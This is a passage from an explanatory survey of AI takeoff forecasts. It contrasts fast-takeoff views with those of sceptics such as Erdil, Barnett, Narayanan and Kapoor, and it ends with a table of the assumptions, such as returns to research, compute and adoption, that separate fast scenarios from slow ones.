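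*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half. Mowshowitz notes that when growth is accelerating, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration produces a large error in the predicted date. He also reports that Christiano, whose slow takeoff scenario always ended in very fast progress, now expects that stage very soon. The shift among people who previously disagreed deserves more weight than any single date.

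### Forecasters who expect no burst

According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who have both written for Epoch AI, doubt that AI could gain more than a factor of ten in algorithmic progress by improving its own software. Forethought itself expects at least several factors of ten. If software efficiency doubles every three months, as Forethought assumes, one factor of ten is about ten months of ordinary progress. Making that much progress in a few weeks would be noticeable, but it wouldn't take AI far beyond human level.

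Erdil and Barnett think most of AI's value will come from automating work across the whole economy, with automated research only a small part of that. Growth would then depend on building chips, data centres and machines, and on AI learning many different jobs. The economy could still change enormously, but the change would take years and people would see it happening.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the sceptics' reasoning with a stealth bomber. Engineers who took complete plans for one to ancient Rome would still need centuries to build the coal, steel, aluminium and microchip industries it requires. Believers in a fast takeoff reply that a superintelligent AI would find shortcuts. For AI software, the believers have the stronger argument, because improving it requires no new industries. But it does require training runs and experiments, so the remaining disagreement is over how much progress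 clever researchers can make without more chips.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity. They distinguish improving AI methods from building useful products, and both from adopting those products. Adoption is slow because companies have to reorganise, regulators have to approve new uses, and people have to learn what the systems can be trusted with. They therefore expect the large effects to take decades. Their argument is strong on the economy but has less bearing on AI laboratories, where developers can start using a new model the day they finish it.

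Surveys of AI academics also give much later dates than the models do, though the answers depend heavily on the question. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 under another definition. The 69-year gap between answers to two similar questions suggests that most respondents hadn't thought the matter through.

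### The assumptions that separate fast from slow

These forecasts disagree more about a few quantities that nobody has measured near full automation than about the present. Where the modellers gave ranges, the table shows the ends of those ranges.

| Assumption | Faster takeoff | Slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed to go from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks | 10 times as much | A billion times as much |
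| Initial speed-up of software progress when AI takes over all AI research | 32 times | 2 times |
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Possible improvement in software after that point | A factor of 10¹⁶ | A factor of 10⁶, or about 10 before chips run short, for Erdil and Barnett |
| Research taste alone | Each doubling of speed takes 30% less time than the last | Each doubling takes 20% more time than the last |
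| Training | Better software takes effect at once | Each improvement waits for a new training run |
| Compute during the takeoff | Keeps growing, and AI helps to design and build chips | Stays fixed |
| Steps that must wait for one another | Few, so takeoff can last weeks | Many, so takeoff lasts at least six months |
| What sets the pace | Research inside AI companies | Adoption across the economy |
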